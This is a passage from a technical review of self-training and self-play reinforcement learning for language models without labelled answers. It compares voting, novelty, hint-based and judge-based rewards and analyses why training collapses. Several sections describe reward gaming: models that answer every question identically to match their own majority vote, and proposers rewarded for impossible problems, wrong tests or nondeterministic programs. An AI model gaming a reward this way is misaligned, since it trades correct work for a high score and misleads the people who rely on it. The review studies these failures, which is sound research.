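The benefit was also smaller for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose overall average was 33.5% with INFUSER and 33.2% with an untrained proposer. With only 100 or 200 development questions, INFUSER did worse than the untrained proposer, because so few questions give a poor estimate of the direction in which to improve.

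A weak gradient would be a greater obstacle on targets like SOAR's. INFUSER's starting 8B model answers about 31% of SuperGPQA questions correctly, so many groups of eight attempts contain both passes and failures. At a pass rate of 0.3%, about the rate of SOAR's model on its hard problems, about 19 of 800 questions would have a success in eight attempts, and the whole estimate would depend on those few. INFUSER needs less compute than SOAR, but it probably needs targets that the solver can already solve some of the time.

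The score also fell unexpectedly during training, from a positive value to near zero within about 20 rounds, and stayed there. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the solver learning what the proposer has just found useful, which keeps changing the best direction for the proposer. When they kept the solver and the textbook passages fixed, the score nearly doubled, which supports their explanation.

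### Stepping stones towards hard programs

GASP shows the proposer a hard target problem and asks for an easier one, without measuring the solver's progress. Jana and colleagues use Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and take their targets from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. Of 601 problems, they kept the 146 that no version of the model had solved in 100 attempts. The versions included checkpoints (saved states) from three ordinary reinforcement learning runs and one from *Absolute Zero*.

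The proposer reads a target and writes an easier variant, called a lemma. The system accepts the lemma if the solver's pass rate is between 30% and 70%. The proposer then writes a harder variant of the lemma, called a lift, without seeing the target again, so that it builds on what the solver can already do instead of copying details from the target. The system accepts lifts with pass rates between 10% and 50%. The proposer's reward still depends only on the pass rate, and an executor supplies the correct outputs, as in *Absolute Zero*.

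In one example, the target problem is to find how far a man in iron armour can move through a grid where nearby magnets hold him in place. The lemma is to find the largest connected open area in a maze, and the lift allows diagonal connections. The lemma keeps the central idea of exploring connected cells, but the lift adds difficulty that has little to do with magnets. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that nothing checks whether a variant leads towards its target. They also found that the proposer often copied a problem's story instead of the idea behind it.

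On 216 later LiveCodeBench problems, GASP reached a pass@20 of 33.7%, compared with 31.2% for *Absolute Zero* and 33.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the 601 real problems. The gain over *Absolute Zero* is five or six problems. It may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint of each GASP run by its score on these same 216 problems. The *Absolute Zero* figure comes from one published checkpoint, which its developers chose using a wider range of tests.

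GASP also solved 11 of the 146 targets, counting a target as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeded at any checkpoint in any of three runs. A problem solved at one checkpoint was often unsolved at the next. Jana and colleagues stress that none of the baselines solved any of the targets, which is partly because they had removed every problem that a baseline did solve. With new random attempts, a baseline might solve a few as well, just as SOAR's untrained model solved some problems that it had failed 128 times. A version of GASP that asked for hard variants straight away solved only two targets, which is better evidence that the two steps help.

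### Practising on variants of one theorem

AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, can focus its training on a single difficult theorem. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, first train a 3-billion-parameter network on about 80 million formal statements, which another model translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. The network suggests proof steps in Lean, and a search procedure tries combinations of them. If the search fails on a difficult theorem, the system generates many variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, and continues reinforcement learning on them. Lean checks every proof, so a badly chosen variant may waste time but can't lead to a reward for a false proof.

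The table shows the share of problems solved in two collections, one from past International Mathematical Olympiads and one from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A TPU is one of Google's AI processors.

| Method | Computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
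| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants raised the share of problems solved by about 15 to 17 percentage points over the longest search, but used a thousand times as much computation. Between the first two rows, search gained 4 to 4.5 points for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, another thousandfold increase would have added 12 to 13.5 points, close to the gain from training on variants. Search may well level off before then, and Hubert and colleagues report that training on variants often finds proofs that more search does not, but the table doesn't compare the two methods at equal computation.

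At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition, after two to three days of training on variants of each. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems. The method is expensive even for a large laboratory, and it requires a formal statement and a proof checker. *TTSR* (2026) applies a similar idea where no checker is available. Its proposer writes variants of questions the solver got wrong, and the solver's majority vote replaces a known answer.

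## When the model's own votes or judgements replace the verifier

When a pseudo-label from a majority vote replaces the known answer, as in *TTSR*, an attempt y earns

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its answer is the most frequent one} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This reward is binary, like a verifier's, but it is intrinsic, meaning it depends only on the model's own outputs. It measures agreement, which does not guarantee correctness.

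### What a vote converges on

Suppose a solver answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the other 40%. As the number of attempts grows, the shares of right and wrong answers tend towards 60% and 40%, so the right answer becomes more likely to win the vote.

Now suppose the solver gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts and one wrong answer in 40%, and scatters the remaining 30% over many other wrong answers. More attempts again bring the shares closer to these percentages, but the most common answer is now wrong, so the vote becomes more likely to be wrong. The table gives the approximate probability that the vote is right in each case, with ties broken at random.

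| Attempts | Right answer 60%, one error 40% | Right answer 30%, one error 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 11 | 75% | 35% |
| 33 | 88% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 11% |

The small rise in the last column, from 30% to 35%, occurs because the scattered answers stop winning votes. If all the solver's errors were scattered, a right answer with a 30% share would win almost every large vote. The danger comes from mistakes the solver repeats.

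Training then makes such a mistake more common. In the second case, ten attempts might produce four votes for the error, three for the right answer and three for other answers. GRPO would give the four attempts that made the error an advantage of +1.22 and the other six −0.82, making the right answer less likely. With a verifier, GRPO would have given the three correct attempts +1.53. If each update multiplied the odds of the majority answer by 1.5, the error's share would grow from 40% to 50%, 60% and 69% over three updates, while the right answer's share would fall from 30% to 15%.

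### Early gains, then one answer for everything

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested how long voting helps before errors take over. They took human-written mathematics problems, withheld the answers, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLOO on its own votes. Each update used 32 attempts at each of 16 problems, and the same attempts were used for both voting and training. They ran this on 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and the 17,398 competition problems from *DAPO*, and compared it with training on the true answers.

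At its peak, training with the model's own votes roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on three held-out competition tests. When the training problems came from MATH or AIME, this peak matched the peak from training with true answers, within statistical uncertainty. When they came from the harder DAPO set, it reached about 75% of the final performance of training with true answers.

On the *DAPO* problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while training with true answers continued to improve the model. At 16 problems per update, the model had seen only 37% to 55% of the problems by then, so the collapse didn't require repeating problems. On MATH, a similar collapse came after more than two passes through the data.

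The reward rose sharply just as accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues read the model's outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This is an optimal strategy under the voting reward, because a model that answers "1" to every question always matches the majority vote. It is also hard to escape, because once all 32 attempts at each question agree, they receive the same reward and provide no signal for training.

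When the researchers trained the model on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it also settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, but its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that with so few problems, the model settles on an answer to each and stops receiving updates before it learns to give the same answer to all of them. The trained model's votes were only slightly more accurate than the untrained model's.

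They tried three remedies for the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** They held out 1% of the *DAPO* problems, about 174, and used the true answers to find the point at which accuracy peaked. The peak came at nearly the same point on the other tests, so a small labelled set was enough.
- **Fixing the labels.** The untrained model voted once on each problem, and these labels never changed. Training became much more stable and worked about as well as voting afresh at each update. A fixed label can be wrong, but the solver can no longer earn a full reward by giving the same answer to everything.
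- **Using easier problems.** They kept the easiest third of the problems, judged either by the true pass rate or by the size of the majority, which needs no labels. The model trained for three passes without collapsing and came close to the results of training with true answers on the full set.

### Keeping minority answers in play

Training on majority votes can leave a model with only one answer to each problem long before it gives the same answer to every problem. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the AIME 2024 problems, without answers, using an earlier voting method called TTRL. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, but pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, fell from 32.4% to 16.7%. The two final figures are equal because the trained model solved five of the 30 problems on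 every attempt and never solved the others, so extra attempts didn't help.

Their own method, EVOL-RL, keeps the vote but also rewards unusual reasoning. The system represents each attempt's reasoning as a list of numbers and measures how similar the attempts are. Its novelty score is

$$u = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{s} + m)$$

where s̄ is the attempt's average similarity to others on the same side of the vote and m is its highest similarity to any other attempt. After rescaling the scores on each side to run from 0 to 1, written ũ, the reward is

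$$r = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde{u} & \text{for a majority answer} \\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde{u} & \text{for a minority answer} \end{cases}$$

An attempt with a minority answer never gets a higher reward than one with the majority answer, but it is penalized less if it is more novel. This slows the loss of a correct minority answer but usually doesn't reverse it. For example, if novelty averages one half in both groups and 40% of attempts give the majority answer, the mean reward is −0.15. Even the most novel minority attempt gets −0.5, which is below the mean, so training makes it less likely.

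EVOL-RL also adds a bonus for keeping the model's word choices varied (the entropy bonus) and allows a single update to raise the probability of a rare successful output further than usual. The table shows single-attempt accuracy and pass@16 for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on the AIME 2024 problems.

| Method | AIME 2024, used in training | AIME 2025, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% / 32.4% | 5.5% / 30.0% |
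| TTRL | 16.7% / 16.7% | 4.6% / 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 20.6% / 40.9% | 17.1% / 42.0% |
| EVOL-RL without the novelty score | 17.7% / 35.6% | 15.9% / 37.4% |
| EVOL-RL without the entropy bonus | 10.0% / 31.4% | 6.6% / 27.8% |

Here the entropy bonus mattered more than the novelty score, but the novelty score mattered more when the training data was 500 MATH problems. In that setting, removing the novelty score cut pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%, while removing the entropy bonus cut it only to 38.5%. Zhou and colleagues also prove that a small reward for variety leads an ideal policy to use every kind of correct solution. But they assume that the reward identifies correct answers, so the proof doesn't apply when the majority is wrong.

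### Self-written questions with voted answers

R-Zero applies voting to questions that the model writes itself. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer trains for five updates against a fixed solver.
2. The trained proposer writes 8,000 mathematics questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the label.
3. The system keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label.
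4. The solver trains for 15 updates on these questions and their stored labels.

R-Zero's labels stay fixed within a round but change between rounds, so the method falls between the two kinds of labelling that Shafayat and colleagues compared.

Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 6.49 points in mathematics, from 42.6% to 49.1%, and by 7.54 points in general reasoning. But their results table shows a general reasoning gain of 4.81 points, from 26.34% to 31.15%. For the 8B model, the general reasoning gain is 5.13 points in the text and 2.52 in the table. When Chu and colleagues reran R-Zero on the 4B model for comparison with J-Zero, the model's mathematics average rose by 4.1 points.

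R-Zero nearly matched training on human-labelled problems, even though it has no answer key. On the same seven mathematics tests, the 4B model averaged 49.9% with R-Zero and 50.5% with the labelled problems. Running R-Zero first and then training on the labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than using the labelled problems alone.

However, the labels became less accurate each round. Huang and colleagues checked samples of them using two outside language models, GPT-4o and Gemini.

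| Round | Mathematics score | Correct labels according to GPT-4o | Correct labels according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5% | not measured | 42.2% |

By the third round the two estimates differ by 14 points, so the true level is uncertain, but both show a steep decline. These errors are more harmful than those in SOAR's problems, where a wrong answer often had no effect because the solver never produced it. In R-Zero, the solver has given the label in at least three of ten attempts, so a wrong label usually reinforces a mistake it already makes.

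Even so, the 4B model improved in the third round, when perhaps half of its labels were wrong, and got worse only in the fourth. Smaller models declined sooner. A 0.6B model was at its best after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, and declined in the second, when 53.4% were correct. Huang and colleagues say the decline began at 70.6%, and argue that label errors therefore can't be the only cause. They suggest that a loss of variety or a build-up of the model's own biases may also contribute. But the figure for the round in which the model declined is 53.4%, which is closer to the level at which the 4B model declined, although the 4B model had still improved with labels that were 48.8% correct.

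### Why votes fail at the edge of ability

R-Zero rewards the proposer for questions that divide the solver's answers, and a vote is least reliable on those questions. If a question has only two competing answers and the solver gives the right one 90% of the time, a vote of ten attempts will be correct 99.9% of the time. If the solver gives the right one 55% of the time, the vote will be correct only 62% of the time.

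R-Zero's filter makes this worse by removing questions with near-unanimous answers. It discards 93% of questions of the 90% kind and keeps 87% of the 55% kind. The 55% kind would be excellent training material if a verifier checked the answers, because the rewards would vary and still be accurate. But R-Zero takes its labels from a vote, so the disagreement that makes the rewards vary also makes the label doubtful.

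The figures from GPT-4o show that voting helped less as the questions got harder. The solver that voted in the first round answered 48% of the sampled questions correctly, and its votes were correct on 79%. By the third round, the current solver answered 45% correctly, and its votes were correct on 63%. The gain from voting fell from 31 percentage points to 18, which suggests that the solver repeated the same mistakes more often on the later questions.

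Using easier problems, as Shafayat and colleagues did, makes the labels more reliable, but the solver already answers many of those problems correctly. A system without a verifier has to balance the reliability of its labels against the need for problems the solver still gets wrong.

### Votes for arithmetic and tests for code

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, use one model as both proposer and solver, given only a prompt describing the kind of problem to write. They choose how to check answers according to the subject. In arithmetic and algebra, checking an answer is about as hard as finding it, so the solver makes four attempts and votes on the answer. The proposer earns 1 if at least two answers agree but not all four do, and 0 otherwise.

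One of the printed examples shows how a vote could reinforce a mistake. The problem is 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver rounds 384 ÷ 104 down to 3 and answers 235, but the exact value is about 235.69. If most attempts round down this way, the vote marks 235 as correct and training encourages the solver to drop fractions. The researchers warn that the method does not correct errors the model makes consistently.

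For programming, the proposer writes a problem and five tests, each with an input and an expected output. An executor runs the solver's program on the tests, and the solver's reward is the share it passes. This is only partly an outside check, because the proposer supplies the expected outputs, whereas in *Absolute Zero* the executor computes them.

A wrong test can even raise the proposer's reward, because the proposer gets 1 when the solver passes some tests but not all. Suppose the proposer writes an easy problem with four correct expected outputs and one wrong one. A correct program passes four of the five tests, so the solver gets 0.8 and the proposer gets 1. If all five outputs were correct, the program would pass every test and the proposer would get 0.

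The experiments used models with 3 billion parameters. In a control, the solver earned a reward just for putting its answer in the required format.

| Test | Before training | Format reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |
| Codeforces programming problems | 32.0% | not tested | 39.1% |

In multiplication, most of the gain came from the votes. In linear equations, the format reward alone produced about 70% of the gain, and the rest was about five more correct answers on the 100 test questions. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached at any point in 100 updates, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would at a stopping point chosen in advance.

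### Requests with no single right answer

Voting requires answers that can match. Two good letters of complaint may not share a single sentence, so there is nothing to count. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, instead measure how much a hint changes the solver's answer. The proposer writes a request, such as explaining compound interest to a child, and a short hint, such as using a jar of sweets as an example. The solver answers without seeing the hint, and the system then calculates how much less likely that answer would be with the hint in the prompt:

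$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\right]$$

Here q is the request, h is the hint, and a is the solver's answer, which has T tokens. δ is close to zero if the hint adds nothing, and larger if the hint would have led the solver to write something different. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repetitive requests. In the first round's training data for Qwen3-8B-Base, the average δ was between 0.04 and 0.06 for each type of request, so on average the hint made each token of the original answer about 4% to 6% less likely.

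The solver then writes a second answer with the hint. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the second answer over the first when it sees only the request. This is meant to teach the solver to do without the hint.

But δ measures how much a hint would change an answer, whether or not the answer would improve. A hint to reply in French would make an English answer very unlikely and so earn a high reward. G-Zero therefore trains the solver only on pairs in the lower half of the δ values, and discards hinted answers that are repetitive or much longer than the originals. These filters would probably remove the French reply, but not an answer that is slightly worse than the original. Huang, Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the solver can end up from the best possible policy, but the limit is useful only if most of the hinted answers are better than the originals,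 and nothing in the system checks this.

After two rounds of G-Zero, the average of seven test scores rose from 33.95% to 35.43% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77% to 43.90% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the seven scores come from the same instruction-following test. The evidence that G-Zero improves open-ended writing is mixed. On AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended answers, Llama improved from 24.1% to 27.9%, but Qwen fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. R-Zero raised Qwen's scores on both AIME tests by more than G-Zero did, but made Qwen worse at following instructions and lowered its average to 32.59%.

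### Training the judge along with the solver

J-Zero scores open-ended answers with a judge that predicts people's preferences. The proposer's reward rises as the solver's average score falls, so the proposer could receive the highest reward for an impossible request. To find useful requests for training, the system has the solver answer each of many candidates several times, then keeps the ones whose answers get the most varied scores from the judge.

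A solver can't learn distinctions from a fixed judge if the judge's scores don't reflect them. Chu and colleagues therefore train the judge too, on pairs of answers ranked by how the system produced them rather than by the judge's own scores. In half of the pairs, they rank the solver's answer above the proposer's answer to the same request, because only the solver is trained to answer well. For the other half, the proposer splits the request into three to five subtasks, the solver answers each, and the proposer combines the results. They rank this combined answer above the solver's direct answer.

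These rankings were often wrong at first. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to choose the better answer in each pair. In the first round, it chose the solver's answer over the proposer's in 87.9% of comparisons, but the combined answer over the direct one in only 21.1%. Averaged over the two kinds of pair, about 55% of the rankings were right, little better than chance. From the fourth round, Claude chose the combined answer more than half the time, and later 70% to 80% of the time, while the share of comparisons in which it chose the solver's answer over the proposer's fell to about 66%.

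The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

| Method | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero improved through all ten rounds, whereas R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after the second round and then declined. With a fixed judge, J-Zero did almost as well for three rounds and then levelled off, which is good evidence that training the judge prolongs the improvement.

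Much of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero comes from the judge it starts with, Skywork-Reward-V2, which had already been trained on a large amount of preference data to score answers. With this judge held fixed, J-Zero still beat R-Zero by 3.1 points on checkable tasks and 3.7 on open-ended ones. The full method led by 4.7 and 8.1 points. J-Zero therefore relies on outside data through its judge, although it adds none during its own training loop.

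Language models also scored the open-ended tests, so part of the gain could come from a style that such models score highly. On RM-Bench, a separate test of judges, the trained judge's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on the pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, which is evidence against this explanation. The gains were much smaller with another starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which improved by only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

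### What still comes from outside

Like *Absolute Zero*, all of these methods depend on pretraining and human-written prompts. People also need some way to decide when to stop training. This matters especially with voting, because the reward can keep rising after accuracy has begun to fall, and people can detect this only by testing the model on labelled problems. The table lists the main outside information that each method uses.

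| Method | Outside information |
|---|---|
| Voting by Shafayat and colleagues | Human-written problems without answers, plus a small labelled set if training stops early |
| EVOL-RL | Human-written problems without answers |
| R-Zero | A prompt asking for competition mathematics |
| *Self-Questioning Language Models* | A prompt describing the problems, an executor for code, and test scores to pick the best result |
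| G-Zero | A prompt listing types of request, and rules for filtering answers |
| J-Zero | A prompt listing types of request, a judge trained on preference data, and test scores to choose the final version |

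## Filtering problems and the collapse of training

The executor in *Absolute Zero* rejects programs that crash or give different outputs on two runs, and it supplies the correct answers for the solver's reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two functions to find out which one keeps training stable. They conclude that the data gate, their name for the filter that controls which proposed problems enter the training pool, matters more than the reward.

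### Seven combinations of gate and reward

In the main task, the solver reads a Python function and an input and predicts the printed output. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, writes and solves the problems, and GRPO trains it for up to 700 updates. The gate keeps a problem out of the pool unless it passes the executor's checks. With the gate off, any response in a readable format enters the pool.

The solver's reward can be grounded or intrinsic. The grounded reward is 1 if the answer matches the executor's output and 0 otherwise. The intrinsic reward is the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer, so an answer given in five attempts gets 5/16. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's pass rate, and it also has two versions. An answer passes if it matches the executor's output in the grounded version, or the output the proposer predicted in the intrinsic version.

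Python has complications such as decimals and unordered sets, and the model has already learned it in pretraining. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a small language with two whole-number variables and 15 operators. If x is 3 and y is 4, ADD(x, MUL(2, y)) has the value 11. An expression has at most one value for given x and y, and it has none if, for example, it divides by zero. The gate accepts an expression only if it has a value for all 25 combinations of x and y from −2 to 2.

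The table shows accuracy on test problems after training. Before training, the model scored 14% in Python and about 53% in the small language.

| Gate | Proposer | Solver | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | Grounded | Intrinsic | 67% | 63% |
| On | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
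| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.7% | 18% |

The experiment omits the eighth combination, an intrinsic proposer and a grounded solver with the gate on.

In Python, every run with the gate improved and every run without it collapsed. The same happened on tests of predicting inputs and writing code. In the small language, only the solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed. The test had 150 expressions, which gives a standard error of about four points, so it can't distinguish the grounded solvers without a gate from the untrained model. The gains with the gate are only about two standard errors.

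Pu and colleagues report no repeated runs. For comparison, *CompassPlay* reran *Absolute Zero*, with its gate and executor rewards, from three random seeds, and the average programming score had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The collapse in Python is far larger than that. The four-point difference between rewards with the gate on is harder to judge, because each *CompassPlay* score is an average over three tests and 11 checkpoints, which smooths out much of the variation.

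### Agreement on a wrong answer

Suppose that seven of the solver's 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, five give the right answer, and the other four all differ. The wrong answer gets a reward of 7/16, the right one 5/16 and each of the others 1/16, so the GRPO advantages are about +0.89, +0.05 and −1.62. A majority vote would make the right answer less likely straight away, while this reward slightly reinforces it at first. But the wrong answer still becomes more likely fastest. Once ten attempts give the wrong answer and five give the right one, the right answer's reward is below the mean, and training starts to make it less likely.

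Once all 16 attempts agree, they all get the maximum reward, so the group gives the solver no signal to move away from that answer, even if it is wrong.

Pu and colleagues measure the gap between the solver's average agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training problems. Without the gate, the gap in Python reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 updates, meaning the solver almost always agreed with itself and was almost never right.

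Invalid problems make this worse because a solver's attempts can agree on an answer to a problem that has none. If all 16 attempts give 0 as the answer to 5 divided by 0, they all get the maximum reward. Under a grounded reward, they would all get nothing, and the group would have no effect on training. This probably explains why the grounded solvers held steady in the small language.

With the gate on, the agreement reward raised accuracy in Python from 14% to 67%, even when neither role's reward used true outputs. The executor checked only that the programs ran and gave repeatable outputs, so the improvement must have come largely from the model's existing knowledge of Python, and perhaps from learning the expected answer format.

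### Programs without a fixed output

A grounded reward fails differently, when a program's output can vary between runs. For example, if a program prints a set of three words as a list, Python can order the words in six ways. Even a solver that understands the program perfectly will match the recorded output only about one time in six, and GRPO then reinforces those lucky guesses.

Without the gate, the proposer wrote more and more programs of this kind, along with programs whose output depended on how Python displays decimals or on side effects. Pu and colleagues say these programs filled the pool and made the reward uninformative. That can't be the whole explanation, because a merely uninformative reward might have left accuracy near 14% instead of driving it almost to zero. Training must also have taught the solver something harmful, but Pu and colleagues don't identify what it was.

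The proposer's reward may have encouraged this. As published, the formula gives the full reward of 1 for a problem that the solver never solves, so the proposer gets the highest reward for writing impossible problems. *Absolute Zero* gives no reward for such problems. Its rule would remove the incentive to write them, but not the incentive to write programs like the one with three words, which would still receive 0.83 at a pass rate of one in six.

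### When the proposer knows the true outputs

When Pu and colleagues combined a grounded proposer with an agreement-rewarded solver and no gate, the Python run collapsed in fewer updates than with an intrinsic proposer. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, since access to true outputs might be expected to make the proposer safer. They attribute the faster collapse to the grounded proposer's cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts converge more easily. The solver learns to agree with itself sooner, and its reward does not depend on whether the agreed answer is correct.

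The explanation is plausible but incomplete. With the gate on, the same kind of proposer and solver trained only on clean programs and reached 67%, so clean programs alone can't cause the collapse. They would have to speed it up only when bad programs are also present, which the experiment doesn't test. The published reward formula also doesn't explain why the proposer would prefer clean programs, since it rewards unpredictable ones at least as much. In the small language, the run with the grounded proposer finished higher, at 38% compared with 18%. The only evidence for the paradox is therefore the speed of collapse in a single pair of Python runs.

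### How much leakage training can tolerate

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested a gate that admitted every valid program and a fixed share of the invalid ones (the leakage). Both roles had intrinsic rewards. With no leakage, the average gap between reward and accuracy late in training was 0.16, and test accuracy was 67.4%. At 5% leakage, the gap rose to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed, at 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at 20% leakage but only 0.4% at 40%.

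On a broader test that mixed output prediction with other tasks, the model scored 32.9% at 40% leakage, slightly above its starting score of 31.3%. The score fell below its starting point only at 70% leakage. Someone watching only this test would have missed the collapse in output prediction, the task the model was practising.

The gap on the training problems therefore gives the earliest warning, although part of it may not come from the solver. A program that crashes has no correct answer. If the calculation counts every answer to such a program as wrong, admitting more of them widens the gap even when the solver hasn't changed. The gap would still show that the pool was contaminated. Measuring the gap requires true answers, which a system that relies on votes doesn't have.

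A filter that lets through 5% of invalid problems can also produce a pool in which much more than 5% of the problems are invalid. If half of the proposals are invalid, about 4.8% of the admitted problems will be too (0.025 out of 0.525). If nine in ten are invalid, the share rises to 31%. The pool can therefore get worse as the proposer gets worse during training, even if the filter's error rate never changes.

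In one further run, the gate was strict for 150 updates and then leaked 5%. Accuracy was 42.0% after 450 updates, compared with 67.4% under a strict gate, and 48.1% after 500, compared with 68.6%. Pu and colleagues conclude that loosening the gate doesn't help even once training has settled. But the same leak had done almost no harm when present from the start. Either a late leak does more harm or single runs vary a great deal, and it would take repeated runs to tell which.

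### Does the gate decide the outcome?

Pu and colleagues report that training was stable under every reward they tested when a strict gate was in place, and that no reward was enough to keep it stable without one. The gate depends on the executor. Although the agreement-rewarded solver never received a true output, the executor had tested every program it trained on. The result is therefore good evidence for checking problems from outside, but it provides no evidence that a model can do without such checks.

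In the small language, the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy with the gate off, so the claim that no reward is enough doesn't hold there. Pu and colleagues reply that the language acts as a gate by construction, because its expressions can't have ambiguous values. But the agreement-rewarded solvers used the same language and still collapsed. With the gate off, rewarding the solver for true outputs instead of agreement prevented the collapse, although it didn't produce a clear improvement.

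A set of problems that are all valid is a harder test for the gate. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 17,000 competition problems from *DAPO*. The problems all have known answers, but the researchers rewarded the model for matching its own majority vote instead. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, as in the voting experiments by Shafayat and colleagues. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

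Valid problems therefore don't guarantee stability under an agreement reward. The runs in *Survive or Collapse* may have been too short for instability to appear. They used eight solver problems per update, so 700 updates amount to 5,600 groups of attempts, compared with about 68,000 for four passes through the *DAPO* problems. The models and tasks also differ, and voting may work better for predicting a program's output than for competition mathematics.

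### Why tuning an intrinsic reward may not help

He, Zuo and colleagues tested five intrinsic rewards, including voting and several measures of the model's confidence, and varied four training settings. The model eventually got worse in nearly every run, though not always in the same way. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

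They trace the failures to a common cause. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best policy for the current voting reward changes it to p′, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. The odds of the majority answer are multiplied by the same factor whether that answer is right or wrong. An actual update moves the odds only part of the way. If the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1, so training mostly amplifies the model's initial preference.

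In a small experiment, a model was trained separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with a reward for confidence. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already had. On this account, the result of training depends on how often the model's initial confidence goes with being correct, and adjusting the reward only changes how soon training fails.

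The time to collapse may therefore reflect something about the model. He, Zuo and colleagues recorded when the share of voting rewards that matched the true rewards fell below 1%. Among seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. As they define it, the test needs labelled answers because it compares the voting rewards with the true ones, although they say it needs none.

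### The number of problems

Small sets of problems are an exception. He, Zuo and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 updates when they trained on 32 or 128 problems, but training collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs for 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds. Training did not collapse even on 32 problems chosen because the majority vote was usually wrong, and accuracy on other problems rose.

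Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical explanation. In the simplest version, each problem i has two possible answers, and the model's preference between them is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The term u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is a tendency shared by all problems, such as a bias towards one particular answer, and λ is the strength of the shared influence. With N problems, each u_i receives only 1/N of the training signal, but v receives some from every problem. Adding problems slows the process by which the model settles on a separate answer to each, and so gives the shared bias more time to grow. Collapse begins at about

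$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

problems, where δ is the size of the initial random bias and G is smaller for a model that starts out more confident. For example, if λ is 0.1, δ is 0.01 and the model initially gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, G is about 0.51 and the threshold is about 900 problems. Doubling λ lowers it to about 220. If the model starts above about 79%, this simple version predicts no collapse with any number of problems.

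Ding tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Removing the shared tendency prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. A bonus for a varied overall mix of answers stopped the model from settling on a single answer, but another shared failure then developed and accuracy still fell. Blocking one form of collapse through the reward may only lead to another.

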